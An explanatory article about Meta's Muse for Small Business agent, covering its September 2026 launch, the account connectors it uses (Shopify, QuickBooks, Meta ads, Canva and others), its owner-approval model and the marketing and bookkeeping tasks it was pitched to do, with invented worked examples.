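# Muse for Small Business: Meta's AI agent for running a small company

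## What Meta launched, and how it got there

Muse for Small Business is a set of skills and connections that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, added to its personal AI agent, Muse, on 29 September 2026. An AI agent uses software and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps, instead of only answering questions. The owner of a small firm can now give Muse access to the firm's online shop, bookkeeping, advertising and email, and assign it work that uses them. Meta promises that Muse will not publish, send or spend anything until the owner approves.

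Meta announced the launch in *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which describes an agent that works in the background to help a small business reach its goals. Hale (2026) reported it a day later for the technology site TechRadar, in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business* ("SMBs" are small and medium-sized businesses). TechRadar's full headline described a bigger offer than Meta's post did, an AI "that can run your business for you", and ended with the question "but will anyone actually need it?"

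That doubt about demand predates the business launch. Ortutay (2026) ended the Associated Press story on the consumer version, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, by asking whether people would use it. Four days later, Moore (2026) was harsher in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, whose headline continues "designed by people who don't do real work". Both pieces appeared within days of Muse's release, and Hale's appeared a day after the business additions, so none of the three writers had much of a track record to judge.

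Other outlets focused more on the tasks. In *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses*, Revell (2026) told Fox Business readers that the agent could draft ad campaigns, analyse social media figures and manage content creation. One version of the Fox summary adds calendars to the list and describes Muse as doing all of it "autonomously", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise about approval.

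### What an agent does, and what Muse did for consumers

Ortutay uses the example of an email to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can help someone word a reply, while an agent could in theory read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the answer. An agent combines a conventional computer program that executes a job, such as opening an application, with a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The model lets the program look up what a task requires and complete it without step-by-step instructions.

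Muse is Meta's agent for the general public. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. It runs on an AI model called Muse Spark, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* calls the company's most capable to date. Each user's Muse has its own secure computer in Meta's cloud, where a second agent, Sentinel, checks what Muse proposes to do.

All this looks like a text thread to the user. People can name their agent, give it an avatar and change how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. They can ask it to do an errand, such as sending an email or booking travel, or set a larger goal. For a goal, Muse works out a plan with the user and then works on it alone. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something has changed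 or when it needs approval, for instance before a purchase.

Muse also remembers details and makes unprompted suggestions. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. In another, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner party invitations. Meta also mentions selling a car for more money and getting a bill lowered. These examples come from a launch post, so they show what Meta wanted people to try but are weak evidence of how often Muse succeeds.

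In Ortutay's account, the bigger goals Muse could take on already included setting up a new business, along with a yearlong exercise plan. Business use was part of the pitch from the first day, and Meta gave it a name exactly three weeks later.

### What the business launch added

*Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the launch as new skills and connectors for the existing agent. A skill is a prepared way of doing one kind of task, which the agent can use when a request needs it. A connector lets Muse read from another service and sometimes act in it. The new connectors link Muse to a firm's Facebook Pages, Instagram analytics and Meta ad accounts, and to outside services such as Shopify for online shops and QuickBooks for bookkeeping.

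*Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026) treats the connectors as the main element, which seems right. Muse could already write an email or plan a project, but without the connectors it had no ready access to what a firm sold last month, what it spent, or which advertisement brought in customers. Advice on running a shop is of little use without that information.

The launch also introduced business goals that owners can assign to Muse. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) gives two of them, "run my business" and "find new customers". Once assigned a goal, Muse carries out multi-step tasks, suggests ideas, flags anomalies and reports its progress. An Ideas tab offers suggestions for content, campaigns and better ways of working. TechRadar's headline was therefore less of a stretch than it looks beside Meta's cautious one-line description, since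 an owner can actually set Muse to "run my business". It is a strange instruction, though, because running a business, unlike booking a flight, has no end point or clear test of success. The outcome depends on which smaller jobs Muse derives from the goal and which of those the owner allows.

Muse for Small Business, launched on 29 September, lets people connect Meta's existing Muse agent to their company's accounts. A plumber who already uses Muse to plan holidays can now use the same agent, in the same app, for the firm. The launch included no new agent, model or app, although the descriptions of it can suggest otherwise. Meta calls the product "a personal AI agent", and Engadget's headline, *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* (Bell, 2026), calls it "a version of Muse". Meta sells no separate business subscription, and Foroudian adds that there is no shared licence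 for a team, so each person typically needs their own plan to get full use of it. Because each Muse belongs to one person, a shop with five staff who all want it would have five Muses.

The business features are available to users in the United States and Canada. Muse had started only in the United States, so Meta added Canada during those three weeks. Foroudian describes the business expansion as still in limited testing, with paid features that may vary by region or account. Like other users, owners can reach Muse through its iOS or Android app, at muse.ai, or in WhatsApp. At the September launch, Meta said that support for its AI glasses would follow soon.

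To show that small firms need the product, Meta points to owners who were using Muse before the product launched. Hutchinson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said many owners, including plumbers, grocers and farmers, were already using Muse to find efficiencies in their businesses. If true, that's a reasonable thing to build on, but Wang gives no figure beyond "many", and he is in charge of the models that Muse runs on. *Meta outlines Muse AI use cases for businesses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta followed up in mid-October with a set of common business uses, drawn from examples it had seen so far. Such examples show that some owners use Muse, but not how many tried it and stopped.

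### From March to September

The launch came at the end of six months in which Meta introduced a series of offerings for small firms. *Meta Launches Small Business AI* (Bowling, 2026) dates the start to 25 March 2026, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declared an initiative called Meta Small Business a company-wide priority. It was an internal programme, not yet a product, intended to support entrepreneurship and get more small firms using AI. Zuckerberg invited product managers, designers and engineers from across Meta to join. Naomi Gleit, the head of product, and Dina Powell McCormick, the president and vice chairman, took charge of it, according to Dynamic Business' *Meta wants to make small businesses its next big bet* (2026).

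Meta had a commercial reason for the launch, since small businesses buy its advertisements. More than 250 million of them use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Zuckerberg told staff that small businesses "have always been the majority of our business model". Meta had also seen some return from giving them AI. In January Zuckerberg told investors that firms using its AI image generator for ads were getting 7% more conversions, meaning more viewers bought something or signed up. OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg launches Meta Small Business* describes the plan as playing to a Meta strength while its AI rivals pursued large companies.

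Only a fraction of those 250 million firms can use Muse so far. Meta's *The future is for everyone*, a promotional page with the same title as the launch post, says Meta helps over 35 million American businesses grow. If the two counts are comparable, which they may not be, that is about one in seven, and Canadian firms would add to that share.

On 3 June, at a company event in London, Meta opened Meta Business Agent to businesses of all sizes worldwide. The agent talks to a firm's customers and is a separate product from Muse. More than a million businesses were already using a Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026).

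On 19 August Meta released a Mac app for its ordinary Meta AI assistant, aimed at creators and small businesses. According to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI*, a business could use the app to see which of its posts and ads were working and to write better ones. The app could also connect to a Google Workspace account, which gave it access to the firm's email, calendar and documents. Meta suggested that owners ask it which Instagram posts had done best over the past month, and have it send a report every Monday. Meta added the same features to the mobile app and the website.

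The August release made September's somewhat less novel. Engadget led its summary of the business launch with Muse's new ability to connect to ad accounts and to Instagram and Facebook analytics, but Social Media Today had reported in August that Meta AI could connect to the same sources, plus Google Workspace. The September release, six weeks later, gave this view of a small firm's marketing to an agent, which could go beyond explaining why an ad did badly to draft the next campaign and, once the owner agreed, proceed with it.

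Also in August, Zuckerberg set out the argument behind this work in a 6,500-word essay. He wrote that everyone would have a capable personal agent working around the clock and the tools to create new businesses. Ortutay notes that critics derided the essay as fantastical. Muse followed on 8 September as the first large step towards this vision, and Wang told Axios that the eventual aim was "personal superintelligence" that helps people reach their own goals.

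On 28 September, one day before the small-business launch, Meta started Meta Enterprise Platform, which is for companies more generally. Meta (2026) said its purpose was to help businesses use AI to grow, and announced that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer. In June, Meta had introduced the similarly named Meta Business Agent Platform so that large companies could build and control their own customer-service agents. By the end of September, then, Meta was competing for large companies as well as small ones. MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) describes the business push as a search for new revenue to pay for Meta's pursuit of superintelligence.

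### Muse and Meta Business Agent

An owner could easily confuse Muse with Meta Business Agent, since both come from Meta, work in WhatsApp and can connect to Shopify. The simplest way to tell them apart is that the owner chats with Muse, while mostly customers chat with Business Agent. A customer can message a shop at two in the morning and get an answer in the shop's tone and the local language. Business Agent answers questions about the business, recommends products from its catalogue, books appointments, identifies promising enquiries and closes sales.

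The two agents also differ in how much they do unasked. Business Agent replies to customers by itself, because it would be useless if the owner had to approve each reply. The owner decides when a member of staff steps in. Muse can flag an email that needs a response and draft one, but the draft waits for the owner. Business Agent has more freedom, even though it speaks to strangers on the firm's behalf, because its work is narrower. It works from a catalogue and a diary, while Muse may have access to the firm's books and inbox.

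The distinction between the two products was already blurring in June. Business Agent handles customers' messages, so Meta also had it brief owners each morning on the chats they had missed overnight, at first for a select number of businesses. Meta promised that it would in future "help run all your day-to-day operations", with market research, product insights, intelligence on competitors and links to calendar tools. That promise became the headline of de Boer's Gadget Review article, *Meta’s New AI Wants to Run Your Entire Business Operations*. In September, TechRadar used almost the same line to describe Muse.

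Much of what Meta had promised for Business Agent reached owners through Muse instead. Muse monitors the calendar and inbox, and it can review sales, campaigns and social media activity to draft a growth plan. The two products now overlap a good deal in the work they do for owners, at least on paper, but hardly at all in customer service, because Business Agent still answers the public on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It is unclear whether Meta still plans to give Business Agent the rest of the daily operations or has in effect moved them to Muse. For now, an owner who wants night-time messages answered and the month's expenses checked needs both.

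## How Muse connects to a firm's accounts

Muse has no access to a firm's accounts when it is first installed. To connect one, the owner opens the connectors section of the app, picks a service such as QuickBooks, signs in and agrees to a level of access. Muse can then query the service whenever it needs data for a task, so the owner can ask about last week's spending without first exporting a spreadsheet.

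*Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* (Cross, 2026) reports that each connection uses OAuth, the web's standard method for giving software access to an account without sharing the password. When an owner connects Shopify, for example, the app sends them to Shopify's own sign-in page, so only Shopify receives the password. Shopify then shows which permissions Muse is requesting. If the owner agrees, Shopify issues an access token, a long string of characters that Muse attaches to each later request. Shopify refuses any request outside those permissions, and it can cancel the token without the owner having to change the password.

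Cross writes for Auton AI News, a small trade site, and cites no Meta document for the OAuth detail. The detail is still plausible, because Shopify's published steps for other AI tools follow the same pattern.

The level of access matters as much as the choice of service. Read access lets Muse look at data, while write access lets it change or send something. Meta lets people choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it, and they can change that choice or disconnect a service at any time. Foroudian suggests that firms start with two or three read-only connections and add more as trust builds. That seems sensible, since with read-only access Muse can give bad advice about a price but can't change it.

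### What each connector tells Muse

Foroudian names fourteen outside services in addition to Meta's own accounts. The table groups them by the kind of information they hold. A dash in the last column means that Foroudian, Pogorelec and Cross describe no changes Muse can make there.

| Kind of information | Services | What Muse can draw on | Changes described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta accounts | Instagram professional accounts, Facebook Pages, Meta ad accounts | Results of posts and campaigns, the brand's tone, customers' questions | New ad campaigns, which start paused |
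| Selling and payment | Shopify, Stripe | Orders, stock, customers, payments received | Products, orders and customer data in Shopify |
| Books | QuickBooks | Accounting records, including expenses | Possibly marking expenses as reconciled |
| Brand and design | Canva, Figma | Brand templates and designs | Editable designs in Canva |
| Customer marketing | Klaviyo, HighLevel | Probably customer lists and campaign results | — |
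| Files and team work | Slack, Notion, Asana, Box, Dropbox, Zoom, Granola | Messages, notes, invoices and other documents | Alerts in Slack |

The customer marketing row is partly a guess, because Foroudian lists Klaviyo and HighLevel without describing what Muse reads from them. Klaviyo sends marketing emails and texts, and HighLevel tracks sales leads.

Owners would most want to know whether Muse can change their records in QuickBooks. Cross describes Muse checking expenses against invoices in Box or Dropbox "before marking them reconciled", which would mean changing the books. Foroudian writes that Muse can't close the books, handle payroll or file taxes. Both could be right, since reconciling one expense is a much smaller job than closing a month. An owner who wants the books left alone can check the permissions on the sign-in screen instead of relying on either article.

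Stripe connects to Muse in two separate ways. The connector in the table lets Muse see payments the firm has received, but does not let it spend that money. Link, Stripe's digital wallet, lets Muse pay for things. Stripe says that Muse can use Link at more than a million businesses that accept it, and that elsewhere Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase.

The Canva connector seems to let users create designs as well as view them. Cameron Adams, Canva's chief product officer, told Pogorelec's publication that users could turn an early idea into an editable design in their own brand's style within a conversation with Muse. Adams is promoting a partnership, but he describes the output specifically.

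### The Shopify connector

Shopify's *AI-powered tools*, a help page for merchants, lists Muse among the outside AI tools they can connect to a store, along with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Merchants can use these tools to ask questions about their products, orders and customers, and to manage that data.

According to Cross, Muse can also use a store's inventory and analytics to compare sales with an earlier period, check stock levels and pick out slow-moving products. Shopify has a similar connector for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic's *Shopify* page lists its functions as managing inventory across several locations, creating discount codes, reviewing orders and customer details, and pulling analytics on the store's performance. Muse's version may not have the same functions.

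Shopify gives detailed setup instructions for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and Muse probably works in much the same way. The merchant installs the Shopify app from inside the AI tool, because Shopify doesn't offer these apps in its app store. The tool sends the merchant to sign in to the Shopify admin, the store's control panel. An install page then shows the level of access the tool requests, and the merchant approves or declines it. If a later request needs more access, Shopify asks the merchant to approve it.

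Merchants can't reduce the access they've approved without uninstalling the app. If a merchant grants write access to change prices during the December rush, the app will still have that access in January unless the merchant uninstalls and reconnects it.

Shopify also limits each AI tool to the permissions of the person using it. Under this rule, an employee who can see product data but not edit it couldn't use Muse to edit it. Merchants with two stores have to switch between them, since the apps connect to only one at a time.

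With write access, some AI tools can update product listings, change prices and modify the store's settings. Shopify tells merchants to check, before they finish the setup, whether a tool asks for confirmation before making changes. Meta says that Muse asks before it publishes, sends or spends anything, but it's unclear whether this includes changing a price in a store's admin. Shopify doesn't review the changes, and it holds the merchant responsible for incorrect ones. It also warns that it no longer controls data once the AI tool receives it, and that the tool provider's terms and privacy policy then apply.

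Shopify tightened security for connected apps in November. According to Releasebot's *Shopify Release Notes* (2026), merchants can now see in their settings which sensitive data an app has permission to use and whether its access tokens expire. Shopify also told developers of public apps to list the networks their apps connect from. Access tokens normally work for whoever holds them, but with the list in place, a thief can't use a stolen token from another network.

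Muse also has a shopping link to Shopify, which a store's owner may never have set up. Manic (2026), in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, reports that a default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on the day this link launched. Shoppers' own Muses can use it to find and buy the products. The merchant connector is for the owner and gives access to orders and customer records that shoppers never see.

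### Meta's advertising connectors

In April 2026 Meta opened its advertising system to outside AI tools through its Ads AI Connectors. The Keyword describes two ways to connect, through a program that takes typed commands or through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI agents use other software. With these, advertisers can create, manage and analyse campaigns from ChatGPT, Claude and other compatible agents without opening Ads Manager, Meta's control panel for advertising. Meta released both in open beta to businesses of all sizes.

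Meta's MCP servers use a sign-in similar to Shopify's. The advertiser signs in with a Meta account, uses a consent screen to choose what the agent can access, and can later set each item to "Read" or "Manage" in Facebook's settings. Meta's arrangement is better than Shopify's in this respect because the advertiser can remove write access without ending the connection.

It is less certain that Muse itself uses the April connectors. Cross writes that Muse uses them and offers their 29 tools for reporting and editing campaigns through its chat, but gives no source. Meta's MCP servers work only with agents that Meta explicitly supports. Bland, whose service lets AI agents make phone calls, notes in its setup guide that Muse doesn't list MCP among its ways of connecting. But that guide covers services that users add themselves. Meta controls both Muse and the ad system, so it could have connected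 them another way.

Cross says that any new campaign Muse creates starts out paused, and the owner has to activate it by hand in Ads Manager. This matters more to an owner than the route Muse uses to connect. If that's right, a badly designed campaign can't cost anything until someone has had a chance to look at it in Ads Manager, where its budget and audience are easiest to check.

### Adding a service that isn't on the list

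Owners can also connect services for which Meta offers no connector. The Rundown's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* reports that Muse can write a connector itself if the service has a command-line tool or an API, which is a set of commands that a company publishes so that other software can use its service.

According to Bland's guide, the owner first copies an API key, a kind of password for software, from Bland's website. The owner then asks Muse to connect Bland and enters the key in a secure prompt, which keeps it out of the chat. Muse can then place phone calls through Bland and read the results. A paid plan, which costs $19.99 a month after a cheaper first month, also gives Muse its own US phone number and lets it send up to 100 texts a day, but only to American and Canadian numbers.

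In Bland's second method, Muse sets up the account. Muse shows the owner a link and a short code, the owner opens the link and approves the request, and Muse collects and saves the key. Bland advises people to go back to the first method if Muse lacks the abilities this requires, so the company evidently wasn't sure the second would work.

A custom connector requires more work from the owner than a built-in one. Many companies give API keys broad permissions, and copying a key from a settings page doesn't bring up a consent screen listing the access Muse will receive. The owner has to find out what the key allows and remember where to cancel it.

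Software companies can do this work for their customers. Cross reports that Meta runs a partner programme at muse.ai/platform, where outside vendors can build connectors for Muse on the same system that Meta's connectors use. For example, a company that makes booking software for hairdressers could build one connector for all its salon customers. Meta has said that more connectors are coming, but their number will depend partly on whether vendors think Muse has enough users to justify the effort.

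If none of these methods is available, Muse can use its browser to sign in to a website with details the owner has supplied. This lets Muse use sites that may have no API, such as a supplier's ordering page or a council's permit system. But the owner loses the separate permissions that OAuth provides. A website generally lets a signed-in visitor do everything the account allows, so the limits on what Muse does there have to come from its own approval system.

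### Missing records and blocked sites

Foroudian's list of fourteen services will have gaps for many firms. It doesn't include Square, which many cafes and market stalls use to take card payments, or the craft marketplace Etsy. A potter who sells half their work on Etsy and half through Shopify could connect Shopify in a few minutes and get an analysis that sounds confident but covers only half the business. Muse might be able to fill the gap with a custom connector or its browser, but the owner would first have to notice that the Etsy sales are missing.

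Even a working connection can supply incomplete records. Weld, a company that copies business data between systems, gives an example in its *Changelog* (2026). Some of Shopify's analytics, such as those on customers' searches, aren't complete until a day or two later. Weld's software could read a day's figures while they were still partial or empty and never go back for the rest. In November Weld changed the software to look back five days. An agent that prepares a Monday report on the weekend's trade could run into the same delay.

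Other gaps are permanent. Craftybase, which makes inventory software, doesn't import Shopify's subscription fees or the transaction fees on payments. It also tells users to correct their stock by hand when a customer gets a partial refund and exchanges an item. These are limits of Craftybase and Weld, not known faults in Muse, but they come from the same store data that Muse has to interpret. If Muse calculated a shop's profit without subtracting these fees, the result would be too high.

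Connecting more services helps with this, but Muse then has to recognize when several records describe the same sale, which a bookkeeper would know. A single sale can appear as an order in Shopify, a payment in Stripe and income in QuickBooks, on three different dates. The amounts can differ too, because Stripe takes its fee before paying out. If the owner's books were already muddled, giving Muse access to them won't correct them.

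In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse from its retail website, around the time Shopify agreed to let Muse check out at all the stores on its platform. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify, gets blocked by Amazon*, attributes the block to wider uncertainty about how shopping agents will affect online commerce. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, sees a divide emerging between platforms that welcome outside agents and those that want to limit them.

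The block means that a small firm can't have Muse order its paper and printer ink from Amazon, even if the owner has an account and is happy to approve every purchase. For firms that sell on Amazon, the
 problem is different. Amazon isn't among the services that Foroudian or Pogorelec lists, so Muse has no ready-made way to see those sales. A connection needs the other company's agreement as well as the owner's, and Amazon competes with many of the shops that Muse can now buy from.

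## The tasks Muse was pitched to take over

After connecting a few accounts, an owner can give Muse a single job, such as checking last month's expenses, or set a goal and let Muse choose the jobs. Most of the tasks Meta pitched can start either way. For example, a shopkeeper might ask for a new ad campaign, or Muse might propose one after the shopkeeper sets the goal "find new customers".

### From a goal to a list of jobs

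Muse first works out a plan with the owner, as it does with consumers. iClarified (2026) reports that the plan goes into a Goals tab, where Muse also tracks its progress. Foroudian wrote in September that Muse can adjust its approach as circumstances change.

Suppose a florist sets the goal "find new customers". Muse would probably start with the shop's own records to see who already buys. It could find in Shopify that many of the past year's first-time buyers came in the week before Valentine's Day, when a particular ad was running. It could then draft a similar campaign for the next holiday, with a budget, and ask the florist to approve it. After a week, Muse could count first-time buyers again and report whether the ad was working.

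Muse can do most of this while the app is closed, but the florist has to open it to approve the campaign. If the florist is out on deliveries and doesn't check the phone until evening, the campaign waits until then. Guevara (2026) reports in *Meta Enhances Muse for Small Businesses* that Muse keeps a log of everything it has done.

"Find new customers" is the easier of the two goals to judge, since the florist can count them. But forty new customers who each came for a half-price bouquet might cost the shop more than they bring in. The florist could guard against this with a tighter goal, such as thirty new customers by the end of November for no more than $300 in ads, with no discounts.

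"Run my business" gives Muse no such target. Foroudian describes Muse monitoring email, the calendar and the firm's performance, and flagging messages that need a reply, unusual expenses and chances to grow. In practice, the goal may be little more than a standing request for these checks. Hutchinson writes that owners can also set up automated background flows through conversation. An owner who wants a sales summary every Monday could presumably ask for one.

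### Growth plans

Pogorelec gives the clearest list of tasks, which begins with a growth plan. Muse analyses the firm's sales, ad campaigns and social media activity, then drafts the plan. To do this, it would need access to the firm's Meta accounts and at least one source of sales figures, such as Shopify or Stripe. It would probably find what sold well and when, look for the posts or ads that came before, and suggest doing more of whatever seemed to help.

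The owner receives the plan as a document. iClarified reports that Muse can produce documents, PDFs and interactive dashboards, so the plan could include charts for the owner to explore. Muse can prepare ads or emails, but the owner still has to arrange the orders, staff rotas and new stock.

These accounts contain a lot of information about demand but little about what the firm can supply. For example, a baker's birthday cakes might sell out every weekend and their photos might do well on Instagram, which would suggest advertising them more. If the baker has only one oven and already starts at four in the morning, it might be better to raise the price, or to drop a less profitable product and free up the oven. Muse could suggest this if the baker told it about the oven, and it can remember such details for later, but it probably wouldn't have that information otherwise.

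### Ads and posts

Drafting the next campaign is a smaller job with a more definite result. Muse looks at the firm's ads and content, identifies what is working, and bases the new campaign on that.

Small firms often have too few sales for this analysis to be reliable. If a shop gets 12 sales from a $120 ad and 3 from a $60 ad, the first ad looks twice as good, at $10 per sale rather than $20. But three more sales from the second ad would have made them equal, and in a shop this size, those could come from one family buying presents. Muse would do better to suggest running both ads for longer than to build a new campaign around the first.

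Muse also has more data on a firm's Meta ads than on its other marketing. Foroudian's list of connectors includes Meta's ad accounts but not Google's, and no connector could cover a leaflet or a neighbour's recommendation. Muse can therefore compare two Instagram ads much more easily than it can judge whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. Meta earns money when the owner approves a Meta campaign, which is another reason to get a second opinion on the budget.

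Muse can use Canva to make images. According to Guevara, Canva has confirmed that the connection can draw on the colours, fonts and brand materials in a user's account, search for existing designs and export files. In Guevara's hypothetical example, a café manager who wants to promote a special menu asks Muse for a post, uses Canva to turn it into an image, then checks the prices, times, photos and terms of the offer. Posting an image with an outdated price would be worse than posting none, so this check is important.

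Revell describes the marketing work more broadly, as managing content creation, which could include deciding what to post and when, as well as writing the posts. Muse still needs the owner's approval before it publishes a post, so an owner who wants a new Instagram post every day must approve one every day, unless Muse can ask for approval of a week's posts at once.

### Unusual expenses

Muse can also review a firm's financial performance and flag expenses that look unusual, using data from QuickBooks and any invoices the owner keeps in a connected service such as Dropbox. To do this, it has to group the expenses, compare them with a baseline, and report the exceptions. What it reports depends heavily on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers can show.

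Suppose a grocer asks Muse to check November's expenses, and Muse flags any that are more than 25% above their average for the previous six months. This rule is invented too, and Muse may use a different or looser one.

| Expense (invented figures) | Monthly average, May to October | November | Change from average | Last November | Change from last November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
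| Dairy supplier | $4,200 | $6,300 | +50% | $4,150 | +52% |
| Poultry supplier | $3,000 | $4,800 | +60% | $4,650 | +3% |
| Electricity | $1,800 | $1,740 | −3% | $1,700 | +2% |
| Packaging | $600 | $630 | +5% | $610 | +3% |

The rule flags the dairy and poultry bills. The dairy normally sends two invoices a month of about $2,100 each, and November's books show three. The dairy may have made an extra delivery or billed the shop twice, or someone may have entered one invoice twice. If two of the entries have the same invoice number, an extra delivery is unlikely. Muse could then look in Dropbox for copies of that invoice. If it finds only one, the mistake is probably in the grocer's own books, and emailing the dairy to ask for $2,100 back would be embarrassing.

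The poultry bill is harmless. The shop buys turkeys for Thanksgiving every November, and this year it spent only 3% more than last year. But the rise is larger than the dairy's, both as a percentage and compared with the rule's limit, so a report that lists the biggest percentage changes first would put the turkeys at the top. A grocer would dismiss that alert immediately, and after several like it might dismiss the dairy one as well.

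Comparing each month with the same month last year solves this case, because it drops the poultry bill from the list and keeps the dairy bill. But it needs more than a year of tidy records, which a new shop doesn't have, and it works badly for holidays such as Easter that move between months.

The six-month rule can also miss a real problem. If a supplier raises its bill by 2% every month, the shop pays about 27% more after a year, but no bill is more than about 7% above the average of the previous six. The comparison with last year would catch this eventually. The grocer would do well to ask for both comparisons and to tell Muse about Thanksgiving.

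Muse produces a list of questions for this task. The grocer or a bookkeeper still has to find out what happened, get the money back if the shop has overpaid, and correct the books if necessary, though Muse can draft the email to the dairy.

Dave Hamilton, who presents a podcast for entrepreneurs, raises a different concern in *FridAI* (Hamilton, 2026): he is learning less than he was six months earlier, and he blames AI. The episode also discusses whether this is just the old argument about calculators. The concern may apply to a grocer. Going through the bills by hand every month is tedious, but it teaches the grocer what milk costs, which makes Muse's mistakes easier to notice.

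### Email, calendar and paperwork

Muse can watch an owner's inbox, flag the emails that need a response and prepare first drafts. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* lists Google Workspace among the services the consumer version could connect to, so Muse could reach many firms' email and calendars before the business launch. The business accounts give Muse more information for its drafts. For example, when a customer asks where an order is, Muse could look it up in Shopify before drafting the answer.

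Guevara also mentions drafting client replies and business proposals, which match uses on Meta's page for businesses. Guevara recommends reviewing these drafts before sending them, especially if they contain prices, commitments or delivery dates. A joiner who sends a proposal promising a kitchen by 1 March may have to deliver it by then. Muse can write a plausible date without knowing that the workshop is full until April, particularly if the joiner keeps the schedule on a whiteboard.

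The owner can catch a bad draft by reading it, but may not notice when Muse fails to flag an important email. Someone who relies on the flags instead of reading the inbox could miss a large order sent with a vague subject line. Until the owner knows how good the flags are, it's safer to use them only to decide what to read first.

The calendar work is less clearly defined. Revell's summary for Fox Business includes managing calendars, which could mean appointments or a schedule of posts. Foroudian has Muse monitoring the calendar, which is a smaller task, and Pogorelec's examples don't include a calendar at all. Muse can set reminders and book travel, so it can presumably help with appointments too, though an owner would still have to say which meetings can move.

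Other administrative work is mostly gathering information. Hamilton's podcast suggests connecting Muse to Slack, Zoom and Notion, after which "your morning dashboard practically builds itself". The dashboard might show yesterday's messages from staff, the decisions from a video call and the tasks due today. That could replace 15 minutes of clicking each morning for a six-person firm that already uses these programs, but a plumber who works alone and keeps notes on paper would have no data to put in the dashboard.

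Hamilton also says the agent is like a human assistant in that the owner is responsible for every mistake it makes. This seems right for anything that reaches a customer, since someone quoted the wrong price won't care whether Muse or a new employee wrote the email.

### The Ideas tab

The Ideas tab, part of Muse from the start, offers suggestions the owner didn't ask for, which can draw on whatever the owner has connected. Pogorelec notes that the Meta accounts show Muse what a firm's customers ask about, so if a pet shop's followers kept asking whether it sold food for elderly cats, Muse could suggest a post that answers them.

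The pet shop's owner might do better to stock the food. Muse could suggest that too, but it can make the post almost by itself, while new stock requires a supplier, shelf space and money. Suggestions that Muse can carry out are likely to look easier than those it can't, but that doesn't make them better ideas.

An owner who ignores an idea loses only the time it took to read, so the tab is probably the least risky of the pitched features and a fair way to find out how well Muse understands the firm. If the first ten ideas are generic, Muse's growth plan probably will be too.

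The table below puts the tasks side by side. The third column gives what Muse produces before the owner approves anything.

| Task | Data Muse can use | What Muse produces | What the owner still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth plan | Sales, ad campaigns, social media activity | A draft plan | Supplies missing facts, chooses, carries out most of it |
| Ads and posts | Results of past ads and content, brand materials | An analysis, then a draft campaign or post | Checks the offer and budget, approves |
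| Unusual expenses | QuickBooks records, stored invoices | A list of expenses to check | Finds the cause, recovers money, corrects the books |
| Email | The inbox, plus orders and other records | Flags and draft replies | Checks promises and prices, approves sending |
| Calendar and administration | Calendar, Slack, Zoom, Notion | Reminders, summaries, dashboards | Sets priorities, decides what can move |
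| Ideas tab | Any connected account | Suggestions | Picks the ones worth trying |

### A grocer and an orchard

Meta's two examples of the business owners it has in mind are Tom Mulholland, a grocer in Malvern, Iowa, who works about 65 hours a week, and Henry Bennett of Bennett Orchards in Delaware. They fit Alexandr Wang's claim about grocers and farmers. The technology site Technobezz quoted Mulholland in its report on the launch on 29 September.

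It's unclear which tasks either of them handed over, or how much time they saved. The time saved matters especially for Mulholland, because much of a grocer's week goes on deliveries, shelves and customers, none of which Muse can take on. To use invented figures again, if a grocer spends 10 of those 65 hours on books, email and marketing, and Muse halves that, the saving is five hours, or about 8% of the week. An hour spent checking Muse's work would cut the saving to four hours, or about 6%. Plenty of owners would welcome a free evening, but the grocer would still be working 61 hours a week.

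An orchard has a different problem because its work is seasonal. Bennett's busiest weeks for marketing may well be the busiest for picking, so nobody would have time to read drafts of posts and replies when they would help most. Muse could prepare the season's campaign in winter. It would also have to avoid treating the quiet months as a decline in the business, which would repeat the turkey mistake on a larger scale.

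Both examples are better evidence that owners need help than that Muse can provide it. Few people would doubt that a grocer who works 65 hours a week could use help.

### What falls outside the pitch

The main office jobs left out are closing the books, payroll and tax filing, all of which Foroudian rules out. Closing the books means settling a month's accounts so that nobody changes them afterwards. Payroll means working out each employee's pay, deducting tax and paying on time. Foroudian doesn't attribute these limits to Meta, but they are consistent with the tasks Pogorelec and Guevara report from Meta's announcement, which go no further than analysing sales and reviewing expenses.

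These jobs aren't beyond AI agents in general. Anthropic's *Claude for small business*, the sales page for a rival product, promises that Claude "closes the books, forecasts cash, prepares payroll" and follows up overdue invoices and reorders on a schedule. Claude connects to Gusto, a payroll service missing from Foroudian's list of connectors for Muse, which may explain part of the difference. Meta may also have preferred to begin with marketing, where it has the best data and an error usually costs less than a wrong tax payment.

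Muse may be able to help with some of the remaining tasks. It could probably draft a reminder about an overdue invoice if it had access to the books and the inbox, although Meta didn't pitch that task. With enough sales and expense data, it could attempt a cash forecast. Both uses would be experiments, and Foroudian's three limits are a reason to keep the accountant.

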